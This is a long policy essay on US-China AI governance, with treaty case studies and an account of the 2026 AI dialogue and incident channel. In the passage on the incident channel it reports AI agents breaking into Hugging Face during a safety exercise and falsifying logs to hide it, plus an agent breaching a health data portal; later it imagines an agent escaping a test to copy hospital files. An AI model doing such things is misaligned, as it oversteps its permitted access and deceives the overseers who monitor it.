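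Before the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, China promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent from 2005 levels by 2020. Its total emissions could still rise as the economy grew. China rejected a binding cap and resisted international verification of measures it was paying for itself. The United States and other rich countries wanted those measures open to outside scrutiny.

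A small group of leaders, including US President Barack Obama and Chinese Premier Wen Jiabao, eventually wrote an accord based on voluntary pledges. It provided for international "consultations and analysis" that would respect national sovereignty. The full conference took note of the accord but did not adopt it. Rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, but the chief American negotiator said he did not expect public money to go to China.

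Many Western governments blamed China for the outcome. Chinese officials argued that rich countries had caused most of the accumulated emissions and that poorer ones still needed to grow. Obama also had little to offer because the US Senate had not passed a climate law. China's resistance helped weaken the accord, but even if China had been more flexible, Obama could not have been sure of keeping his promises.

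In November 2014 Obama and Xi jointly announced national climate targets in Beijing. The United States intended to cut its emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and about 20 per cent of its energy to come from non-fossil sources by 2030. By then the Chinese government had domestic reasons to burn less coal. Severe smog had made air pollution a political problem, and Chinese companies had become large producers of solar panels and wind turbines. China was stronger than in 2009, but it also had more to gain from the policies it had to promise.

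The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires less than many governments had sought in Copenhagen. Each country chooses its own target and must report on its progress, and experts review the reports. A country that misses its target faces no penalty. China accepted these reviews, with some flexibility for developing countries, and ratified the agreement together with the United States in September 2016. The agreement binds governments to a procedure more than to a result, so China's ratification is only weak evidence that it would accept a binding limit on AI.

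Donald Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined it in 2021, and Trump withdrew the country again in January 2026, while China has remained a member. In 2025 China promised to reduce its greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035, which many outside analysts considered too little. The joint climate diplomacy that the two countries conducted in 2014 has largely lapsed, but China has kept building renewable power because it serves Chinese industry and reduces the need for imported fuel.

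### The internet

China and the United States took opposite positions on how the internet should be governed. In 2012 China had more internet users than any other country and could censor what they saw. It had much less influence over the worldwide system of names and addresses, which a non-profit organisation in California ran under a contract with the US government. Companies, engineers and campaigners also took part in decisions, an arrangement known as the multi-stakeholder model. China wanted governments to have the main role.

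In December 2012 the members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, met in Dubai to revise a telecommunications treaty that had not changed since 1988. Russia proposed that member states have "equal rights to manage the Internet", including its names and addresses (text reproduced by the American Society of International Law). The Hindu's *89 countries sign treaty, while nearly 50 refuse* describes another proposal, led by the United Arab Emirates and supported by Russia and China, to bring the internet under governments' control through the ITU. Under these proposals, China would have given up little and gained influence.

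The ITU's secretary-general had said the conference would decide by consensus. The chairman then asked for a show of opinion on a resolution about the internet and declared it passed by majority. Intellectual Property Watch (2012) reported that another vote, on countries' right to non-discriminatory access to networks, ended any chance of broad agreement. Of 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and many African countries. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and the members of the European Union, but also Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia, so the division was not simply between rich and poor countries.

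As a result, two versions of the treaty remained in use, according to Digital Watch's *World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12)*. Governments disagreed about whether the new version covered the internet. Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WCIT-12)* explains that the definition of telecommunications had not changed since 1988, but that some read it as including online communication.

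China had enough diplomatic support to help win a majority for internet rules it wanted, but the majority could not bind the countries that refused to sign. In 2016 the American government ended its contract over internet names and addresses and handed oversight to the multi-stakeholder community instead of the ITU. Common rules failed here because Washington and its allies rejected the ones China wanted, partly out of fear of government control of the internet, and not because China was strong enough to reject them.

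### Comparing the cases

China's choices correspond more closely to the terms of each agreement than to how strong China was at the time. The table lists agreements on the same subject separately where their terms differed.

| Agreement | Cost to China | Ease of checking | Side payments | Did Washington want it? | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992 | Low | Hard for secret exports | Few | Yes | Joined |
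| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | High | Easy for large tests, hard for tiny ones | Japanese aid at stake | Yes | Signed, not ratified |
| Three-way nuclear limits, 2020–2026 | High | Hard without inspections | None | Yes | Refused |
| Ozone, 1991 | Moderate | Fairly easy but slow | Multilateral Fund | Yes | Joined |
| Climate, 2009 | High | Moderate | Little for China | Partly | Accepted only voluntary pledges |
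| Climate, 2015 | Fairly low | Moderate | Little for China | Yes, until 2017 | Joined |
| Telecommunications, 2012 | Low | Not the main dispute | None | No | Signed |

China generally accepted rules that demanded little of it or came with compensation, and resisted rules that demanded a lot. The main exception is the test ban, which China accepted when it was isolated and under pressure from countries whose opinion it valued. How easily compliance could be checked explains less of China's behavior. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though secret exports were hard to detect, and it resisted outside scrutiny of its climate measures even though others could estimate its emissions from energy statistics.

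US support was not enough to secure agreement on nuclear limits. But when the United States opposed the telecommunications treaty, the treaty never became a common set of rules. The Paris Agreement survived US withdrawal, though without one of the two largest emitters.

These four cases are enough to reject the idea that China's capability or state capacity alone predicts whether it will cooperate. China rejected nuclear rules when it was poor, joined several agreements in the 1990s as it grew richer, resisted climate limits in 2009, and accepted a weaker climate agreement when it was stronger still. If strength alone led China to either refuse or cooperate, the record would show a clearer trend. But four cases cannot establish a general law, especially since they were not chosen at random and the agreements differed in several ways at once.

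The record also has few examples of full global governance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit China's arsenal, the test ban is not in force, and the Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. Only the ozone treaty made China give up something valuable under binding rules that outsiders could check. It had unusually favourable conditions, including affordable substitutes for most uses and a fund to help pay for them.

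Advanced chips are the most obvious thing to offer China in exchange for limits on AI, but supplying them would be riskier than supplying refrigeration equipment was. Paying for Chinese factories to stop using CFCs did not create a military threat to the countries that paid, whereas a Chinese laboratory with more chips could train stronger models. Washington might therefore be unwilling to offer enough to win Beijing's consent.

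### Where AI differs

AI changes much faster than any of these treaties did. China took 24 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, climate negotiators took six years to get from Copenhagen to Paris, and scientists took six years to trace the illegal CFC-11. Over six years, better methods would reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability about 700-fold, even at the slow end of the range Barnett cites. By the time inspectors found a violation, the limit might no longer restrict anything important. Governments would need to detect violations within months and revise the rules regularly.

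Governments own nuclear weapons and can decide directly how many to keep, whereas private companies build most frontier AI and expect to profit from it. Companies made CFCs too, but DuPont, the largest American producer, could hope to sell substitutes once governments banned the old chemicals. An AI company has no equivalent product to sell if governments prohibit a more capable model. While training remains expensive, a regulator can watch the few large companies at the frontier more easily than the scattered foam workshops that used CFCs.

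The hardest problem in governing AI may be observing what others are doing. Foreign instruments detected illegal CFC-11 emissions after the gas drifted across borders, and seismometers can detect a large nuclear explosion from far away. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace of what the model can do, even if satellites can find the data centre.

The dispute over very small nuclear tests is a closer comparison. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and a Chinese ambassador called the charge groundless. Everyone knew where the test site was, but that did not settle what had happened there. Inspectors with a register of data centres would have a similar problem unless they could also find out what the chips inside were doing.

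## What has China proposed on AI, and what have governments agreed?

China has been asking for global governance of AI since 2017, while the Trump administration openly rejects it. Neither of China's two main proposals would cap the capability of AI systems or let foreigners check what Chinese laboratories are building. By December 2026 the Chinese and American governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to open a channel for incidents. They may also have agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

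### What China's documents ask for

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, through which China finances infrastructure abroad. The day before, the United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China. The Initiative is a short statement of principles, some of which are plainly about those controls. In it, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.

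The Initiative emphasizes sovereignty. It says that anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs or social system. A foreign chatbot that discussed forbidden subjects with Chinese users might violate this principle, as might a covert Chinese campaign to influence a foreign election. The Initiative names no body to judge such cases, so each government can interpret the principle to suit itself.

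China says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system, and wants developing countries to have a greater say in the rules. This principle may attract votes at the United Nations, but it is hard to reconcile with strict limits on frontier AI. Barnett's proposed agreement would start with the United States and China and then require every other country to stay within the same limits. A country that had not yet built a frontier model could use the Initiative's own terms to object that the leaders were preventing others from catching up. China made much the same objection to the nuclear test ban in 1963.

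On safety, the Initiative proposes a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk. It calls on developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and insists that AI always remain under human control. It also asks countries, especially major ones, to be prudent with military AI, and supports discussions within the UN framework about an international institution to govern AI. But it does not set a threshold above which a system would be too dangerous to build, and it includes no deadline or provision for inspectors.

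Premier Li Qiang presented a longer document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of its 13 points concern the spread of AI and include proposals on data centres, electricity, open-source software, training data and help for developing countries. The section on safety calls for classifying risks, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. China would work through existing standards bodies, such as the International Telecommunication Union, and two new UN institutions, a scientific panel and a dialogue. Governments would carry out the plan voluntarily.

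At the same conference Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China had not yet settled the organisation's members and powers, and said it would work them out with countries that wanted to join. Xi promoted the idea again in November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. Such a body could train officials, share models and write technical standards without American members. It would amount to global governance of frontier AI only if its members gave it power to check on them and the United States joined. The US government has ruled out anything similar.

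### Influence over the rules, or fear of the technology?

Many observers see these proposals mainly as a bid for influence. *Shaping AI's Future?*, an academic study that predates the 2023 Initiative, gives the fullest version of this view. It traces a change in Chinese foreign policy. From the late 1970s, Deng Xiaoping told officials to keep a low profile and never claim leadership, because China was poor and needed a calm world to grow. After the 2008 financial crisis, some foreign commentators suggested that China and the United States jointly manage the world's problems. Beijing declined, but the crisis strengthened Chinese critics of Deng's approach, who argued that a passive China would have to live with unfair rules written in the West. Under Xi, who took power in 2012, the guiding phrase became "striving for achievement".

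AI suits this ambition because its rules are still unwritten. China has found it hard to reshape the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which are decades old, but it can help shape the rules for AI from the beginning. China's choice of forum also fits this reading. Every state has one vote at the United Nations, and China is on good terms with many developing countries. An organisation headquartered in Shanghai would presumably give China even more influence.

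China also uses AI governance to seek relief from export controls. In Beijing, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN. It also called for continued dialogue on export controls, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site relaying the South China Morning Post. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose most advanced chipmaking machines China cannot buy, and Berendsen also opposed an American bill to further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. A Chinese economist quoted in the report thought European countries wanted a part in AI governance because they lack the capital and energy to compete at the frontier. The Dutch may therefore have their own reasons for wanting rules on military AI.

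A state can want influence over rules and still intend to follow them. The United States shaped most of the postwar economic institutions to its advantage, and other countries found them useful. *Shaping AI's Future?* also gives domestic reasons for China's interest. One is that automation could threaten the social stability on which the Communist Party's legitimacy depends, since it could force up to 100 million Chinese workers to change jobs by 2030, according to one estimate.

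Other evidence suggests that parts of the Chinese state do worry about losing control of AI. The State Council's 2017 plan listed "robot alienation" among the common problems that countries should study together. Few official documents in any country had described the danger as bluntly as the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024. It describes a future risk that AI could acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

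Actions are better evidence than statements like these, which are easy to make. Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. These controls would make it harder for Chinese firms to win users abroad, which they do by releasing their models freely. But a government could also want the controls only to keep a weapon or a secret out of foreign hands, even if it weren't worried about losing control of AI.

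China probably has both motives. They would lead to different choices if someone offered it a treaty that made AI safer but gave Beijing no larger role in running it, but no such offer exists. China has also never proposed to slow its own laboratories or open them to inspectors, so it seems to fear AI enough to hold talks but has not yet had to give anything up because of that fear. The strength of this fear matters for the optimist's third premise, that each state has reason to fear the technology whoever builds it. Governments that only wanted influence could still reach an agreement, but they would probably argue over who ran it.

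### Declarations and UN votes

In November 2023, two weeks after Xi announced his Initiative, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify shared risks and build policies suited to them, but each could choose its own policies. The declaration did not require any laboratory to stop or disclose anything. China's signature was newsworthy because Air Street Press and others had urged Britain to leave China out.

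At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. In Paris in February 2025, China was one of about 60 signatories of a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The Paris declaration was voluntary, like the Bletchley one, so the American refusal had little to do with avoiding an obligation.

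The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the March resolution, which encouraged safe and trustworthy AI for development, and China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. China led the July resolution, which called for help to build up AI in poorer countries, and the United States co-sponsored it. Both resolutions cover only civilian AI and are recommendations, so the two governments were willing to support each other's texts when those texts did not bind them.

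One treaty on AI does create legal obligations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention for signature in September 2024, and the Biden administration signed it. Countries that ratify it must ensure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. China did not help to draft it. The convention does not cover national security or limit how powerful AI systems can be, so it would not restrain a race to build them even if every country joined.

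American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Six months later, President Biden and Xi agreed that decisions about the use of nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalls. This was the first limit on the use of AI that the two presidents had agreed on, but it was a political statement that did not define human control or provide a way to verify compliance. Both leaders probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither had shown any wish to let AI launch nuclear missiles.

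The UN General Assembly then created two permanent institutions in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and its remit excludes military AI. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, and the first full one was due in Geneva in July 2026. China's action plan had supported both institutions. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted to appoint the panel's members, with 117 countries in favour and the United States and Paraguay against.

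In the same month, at a summit in Spain on military AI, 35 of the 85 governments present signed a list of voluntary principles, but the United States and China did not. This is perhaps the best example of how the two behave on a subject they might fight over. China prefers to make AI rules through the UN, and the United States rejects UN control, but both declined a voluntary agreement outside the UN.

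American opposition extends beyond particular texts to centralised international control of AI in general. In July 2025, three days before Li presented China's plan in Shanghai, the White House published its own action plan. It proposed exporting complete packages of American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies, whose work on AI it criticised as burdensome or vague. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected every effort by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. The usual argument in Washington is that rules would slow America in its race with China.

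Under Biden, the United States led a UN resolution on AI, signed the European convention and sent its vice-president to the Bletchley summit. But Biden also kept tightening the chip controls and never asked Congress for a treaty limiting frontier AI. Washington has since stopped welcoming international discussion of AI, but it was already unwilling to accept limits on frontier models.

### From Beijing to Washington

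The clearest result of the Beijing summit in May 2026 was a Board of Trade, which was to arrange tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The Straits Times attributes an agreement to improve communication about AI risks to both the May and September meetings, but the dialogue and the incident channel both date from September.

The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit for an eighth round of economic consultations. The round included what China's commerce ministry called the two sides' first dialogue on AI under the consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier, outside that mechanism. The American side proposed an alert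 system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

A practical advantage of putting AI under the trade mechanism is that the same officials meet often for other business. But this also exposes the AI dialogue to disputes over tariffs and chips. If China stopped the trade talks to protest an export control, the AI dialogue might stop too, as the nuclear talks did after American arms sales to Taiwan.

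Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published the outcome soon afterwards. Their texts are nearly the same except in what they call the technology. The table compares the White House fact sheet with the Chinese foreign ministry's account, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
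| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" throughout |

News outlets reported the American claim that both leaders had accepted the new term, including CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported an agreement on "artificial intelligence (AI)" in *Urgent* (2026) and did not mention a change in terminology.

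The difference in wording could have mattered legally if there had been any legal obligation. Researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than humans, and a channel for incidents with such systems would have none to handle at present because none exists. The White House uses the word as a synonym for AI, so the two texts probably cover the same things. But the two governments' accounts of the same meeting differed on this word, which is a reason for caution about later agreements that only one of them has described.

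Neither text requires anyone to use the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the word "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. The two countries had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Officials may therefore have to decide which channel to use for an incident that looks like an attack.

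The channel could still be useful when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) get out of control. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that if one power's agents entered the other's sensitive systems, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. A government that had lost control of an agent would want its rival to know, so the channel could help even if the two sides disagreed about everything else.

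Almost at once, Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan reports that the administration had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. The administration therefore wanted dialogue but publicly opposed the global governance that optimists hope it will lead to.

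### From Washington to Shenzhen

Bessent gave the most detailed American account of the dialogue's purpose in his New York speech of 10 November, where he also predicted an exchange of testing methods. According to The Straits Times, he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to keep human judgement in command of the technology. He added that the need for new kinds of risk management would grow as AI advanced. He proposed no limit on what either country could develop, and described economic policy towards China as "de-risk, not to decouple".

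China hosted the APEC summit that month and used the position to promote its agenda. On 17 November Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meeting, announced that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, focused on safe deployment and responsible use, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). APEC works by consensus and its members make no binding commitments. Trump rejected global regulation at the summit two days after Chen's announcement. He also called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed watching.

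The American export rules of 16 November restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). On 4 December a foreign ministry spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", Gulf News reported. The Initiative had made the same complaint about access to technology three years earlier, and nothing the two governments have agreed on AI addresses it.

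Bessent described an understanding on military decisions after the Shenzhen meeting, but no written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, and Washington had not yet published its own when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. China's foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems, Centrum.cz notes. The ministry's general wording about human control repeats a principle from the 2023 Initiative, so on the Chinese account Xi conceded nothing new.

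If Bessent's version is right, the understanding is wider than the one Biden reached, because it covers major military operations as well as nuclear weapons. Its value depends on what counts as human involvement, which could mean confirming every strike or approving a whole operation once and leaving each strike to software. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders in wartime could come to rely on AI's recommendations. A human would then still formally make each decision, but without time to think about it.

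It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date and were settling the agenda and participants. On 24 November Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, was still discussing what the dialogue should take up next, and the article's caption described the next round as planned for that month. The two presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, which might satisfy the American promise of an "exchange" by November, but it would not replace the meeting of officials about incident reports and tests that Bessent had led people to expect.

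### How much further could the talks go?

Chinese analysts tend to think that China and the United States should first define their terms. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two governments agree on shared terms for the risks of AI. An alert about a "serious" incident is useless if the recipient does not know how bad "serious" is. Suppose that an American AI agent escapes from a test and copies files from a Chinese hospital. An American company might call this a faulty evaluation, while a Chinese official might call it espionage. Shared categories would let them discuss the incident in the same terms, even if they still disagreed about it.

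Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, set out a similar agenda in a commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary called for them to define major risks and serious loss of control, and then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. It also called for constraints on a government that failed to report. A duty with consequences for breaking it would go further than a hotline and would be the start of a binding bilateral agreement. But a commentary from a state-affiliated account is a way to float an idea, and Beijing has not formally proposed such a duty.

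The commentary also called for more countries to have a voice. This fits China's general position, although more participants would make it harder to share confidential details of an accident. In the same account, Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested that his state could move first while the federal government was slow. California can regulate the many AI companies based there, but it cannot make promises to China on behalf of the United States.

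Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and employ technical staff to judge whether a case had reached it. He expects one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks officials would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and would have anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons reported quickly to both countries' leaders.

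China may find it easier than the United States to make its companies report accidents to the government. It already requires them to register public chatbots and could add a reporting duty by administrative order, whereas a similar federal duty in America might need a law. Telling a rival about an accident is harder, because an honest report could reveal what a laboratory was testing. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

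According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the limited results of September might already be close to the most that the present relationship allows. America leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up, so neither wants to restrict itself. He still thinks that dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan was similarly pessimistic about an agreement, telling The Straits Times that he saw almost no chance of an arms control treaty for AI any time soon.

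Other experts would consider a smaller result a success. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology sees a conversation about risks as the realistic short-term goal, and Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. But the Geneva talks of 2024 were also a conversation about risks, and two years later the governments had to start again under a different mechanism.

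Abiri suggests a step between a hotline and a treaty. He wants the dialogue to cover what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could write these duties into its own law and exchange information with the other, without inspectors or a shared institution. This would not stop a laboratory from using a dangerous model in secret, but public releases are the part of AI development that each side can observe in the other.

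### Which argument does the record favour?

The table sorts the main steps by the four outcomes described at the start: a communication channel, a bilateral agreement, a universal regime with verification, and a singleton. Declarations and UN resolutions don't fit any of the four exactly. They belong to the patchwork of overlapping bodies that the Carnegie Endowment expected.

| Step | What it binds anyone to | Kind of outcome |
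|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Nothing enforceable; a promise to study shared risks | Part of a patchwork |
| Two UN resolutions, 2024 | Nothing; recommendations on civilian AI | Part of a patchwork |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | A political promise about nuclear weapons, without checks | Weak bilateral agreement |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | Yearly reports and meetings | Part of a patchwork |
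| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Further talks; no duty to report | Communication channel |
| Understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | Unclear; nothing in writing | Weak bilateral agreement, if China agrees that it exists |

None of the entries is a universal regime with verification, and none brings a singleton closer, so the pessimist's conclusion has held so far. In three years of summits, no government has accepted a limit on how powerful an AI system it may build or agreed to let another government check what it builds.

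The evidence gives less support to the pessimist's explanation. It assumes China is strong enough to refuse rules written by others, but nobody has offered China a binding rule on frontier AI to refuse. The US government has not proposed one and has repeatedly said it does not want one. The United States also went from sponsoring a UN resolution in 2024 to voting against a UN panel in 2026. China's lag behind the best American models changed far too little in that time to explain this shift, and the arrival of a new administration is a simpler explanation.

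Beijing can't claim much credit from this comparison. It is easy to support global governance while the other side is sure to block it, and China's texts avoid ceilings and inspections, which are the hard parts. In February 2026 China refused voluntary principles on military AI, as did the United States. Its record on nuclear limits suggests it would also refuse a freeze that left it behind.

The incident channel gives optimists some support. Two rivals with nothing like a common ideology agreed on it within months of a serious accident, roughly as one would expect if they had begun to share a fear of the technology. But the accident mattered more than any change in the balance of power, and the experts' accounts of the talks mostly count against the idea that parity itself brings agreement. Chan thinks that Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident of America's lead,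 and McGuire says that going further is difficult because China is so close behind. Berkowitz, by contrast, sees the deal as an acknowledgement that China is a serious competitor. Perhaps a rival has to be strong enough to be worth talking to but not so close that the leading country is afraid to talk. That range would be narrow, and nobody knows how long China will stay within it.

A duty to report incidents would test the two arguments better than another summit would. Each government would give up some secrecy, but its laboratories could still build what they liked. Each could also partly check the other's compliance, because an agent that breaks into foreign computers leaves traces there. If the two governments cannot agree even on this, a limit on training is very unlikely. If only one accepted the duty, the other's refusal would be the first direct evidence of which government is the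 obstacle.

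## Does expecting a race with China help to cause one?

American opponents of limits on AI often argue that if the United States slows down, China will win. David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. This argument depends on four premises.

1. China is close enough to overtake the United States if American laboratories slow down.
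2. China is racing towards the same goal.
3. China would not slow down in return.
4. Coming first brings a decisive and lasting advantage.

Some critics dispute these premises and also think that if the United States acts on them, it may make some of them true by giving China new reasons to race.

### How close China is, and what it wants

China is less than a year behind the United States on most measures, so it seems obvious that it could catch up. If American laboratories had a seven-month lead and slowed to half speed while Chinese laboratories kept their current pace, the lead would disappear in 14 months.

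This calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides behind the leader and meets less wind. They distill American models, adopt methods that American firms have already proven, and pick up ideas from published research, gossip and theft. If American firms slow down, Chinese companies lose some of this help. If Chinese laboratories slowed to three-quarters of their former speed, the seven-month lead would last 28 months instead of 14. The speeds are invented, but they illustrate how much the result depends on whether Chinese companies slow down too.

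ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, would probably use up part of the American lead but not all of it. If laboratories instead kept building but tested each model for longer before releasing it, Chinese firms would have only older models to learn from, and the true gap might even widen. Delaying releases would not stop theft, though, and Chinese laboratories could still make their own discoveries. China is also at a financial disadvantage, since its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

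It is less clear that China is racing towards the same goal. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). State documents are more cautious, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's planning commission has compared the technology to steam engines and electricity.

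Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's AI chips, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Transformer published its article, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

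None of this rules out a race. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If these shortages are the main reason for the laboratories' restraint, it could end when they get more of both. And a company that stays a few months behind the American frontier will build similar systems, whatever its government intended.

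### Chinese restraint, and the value of coming first

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers getting China to hold back the hardest part of the problem. He told CBS News that AI's military uses make an advantage so tempting that China or another country might carry on while Western companies slowed down (Infobae, *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el "dilema más difícil"*, 2026).

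China has never offered to slow its laboratories, which supports his fear, but nobody knows how it would answer an American proposal for a mutual slowdown. The nearest thing to a test came in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress and continued controls on chip exports. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Both were objecting to a slowdown combined with containment, so their responses don't show how China would answer a proposal on equal terms.

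Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the idea that being first to build one would be decisive rests almost entirely on theory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes wide disagreement about it. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missiles or by building a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and others expect espionage to make any advantage brief.

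The Trump administration has not settled the question. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant the world using American technology instead of China's. By that definition, slower progress at the frontier might lose American companies some customers, but it would not put the country at China's mercy.

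### How the claim reached Washington

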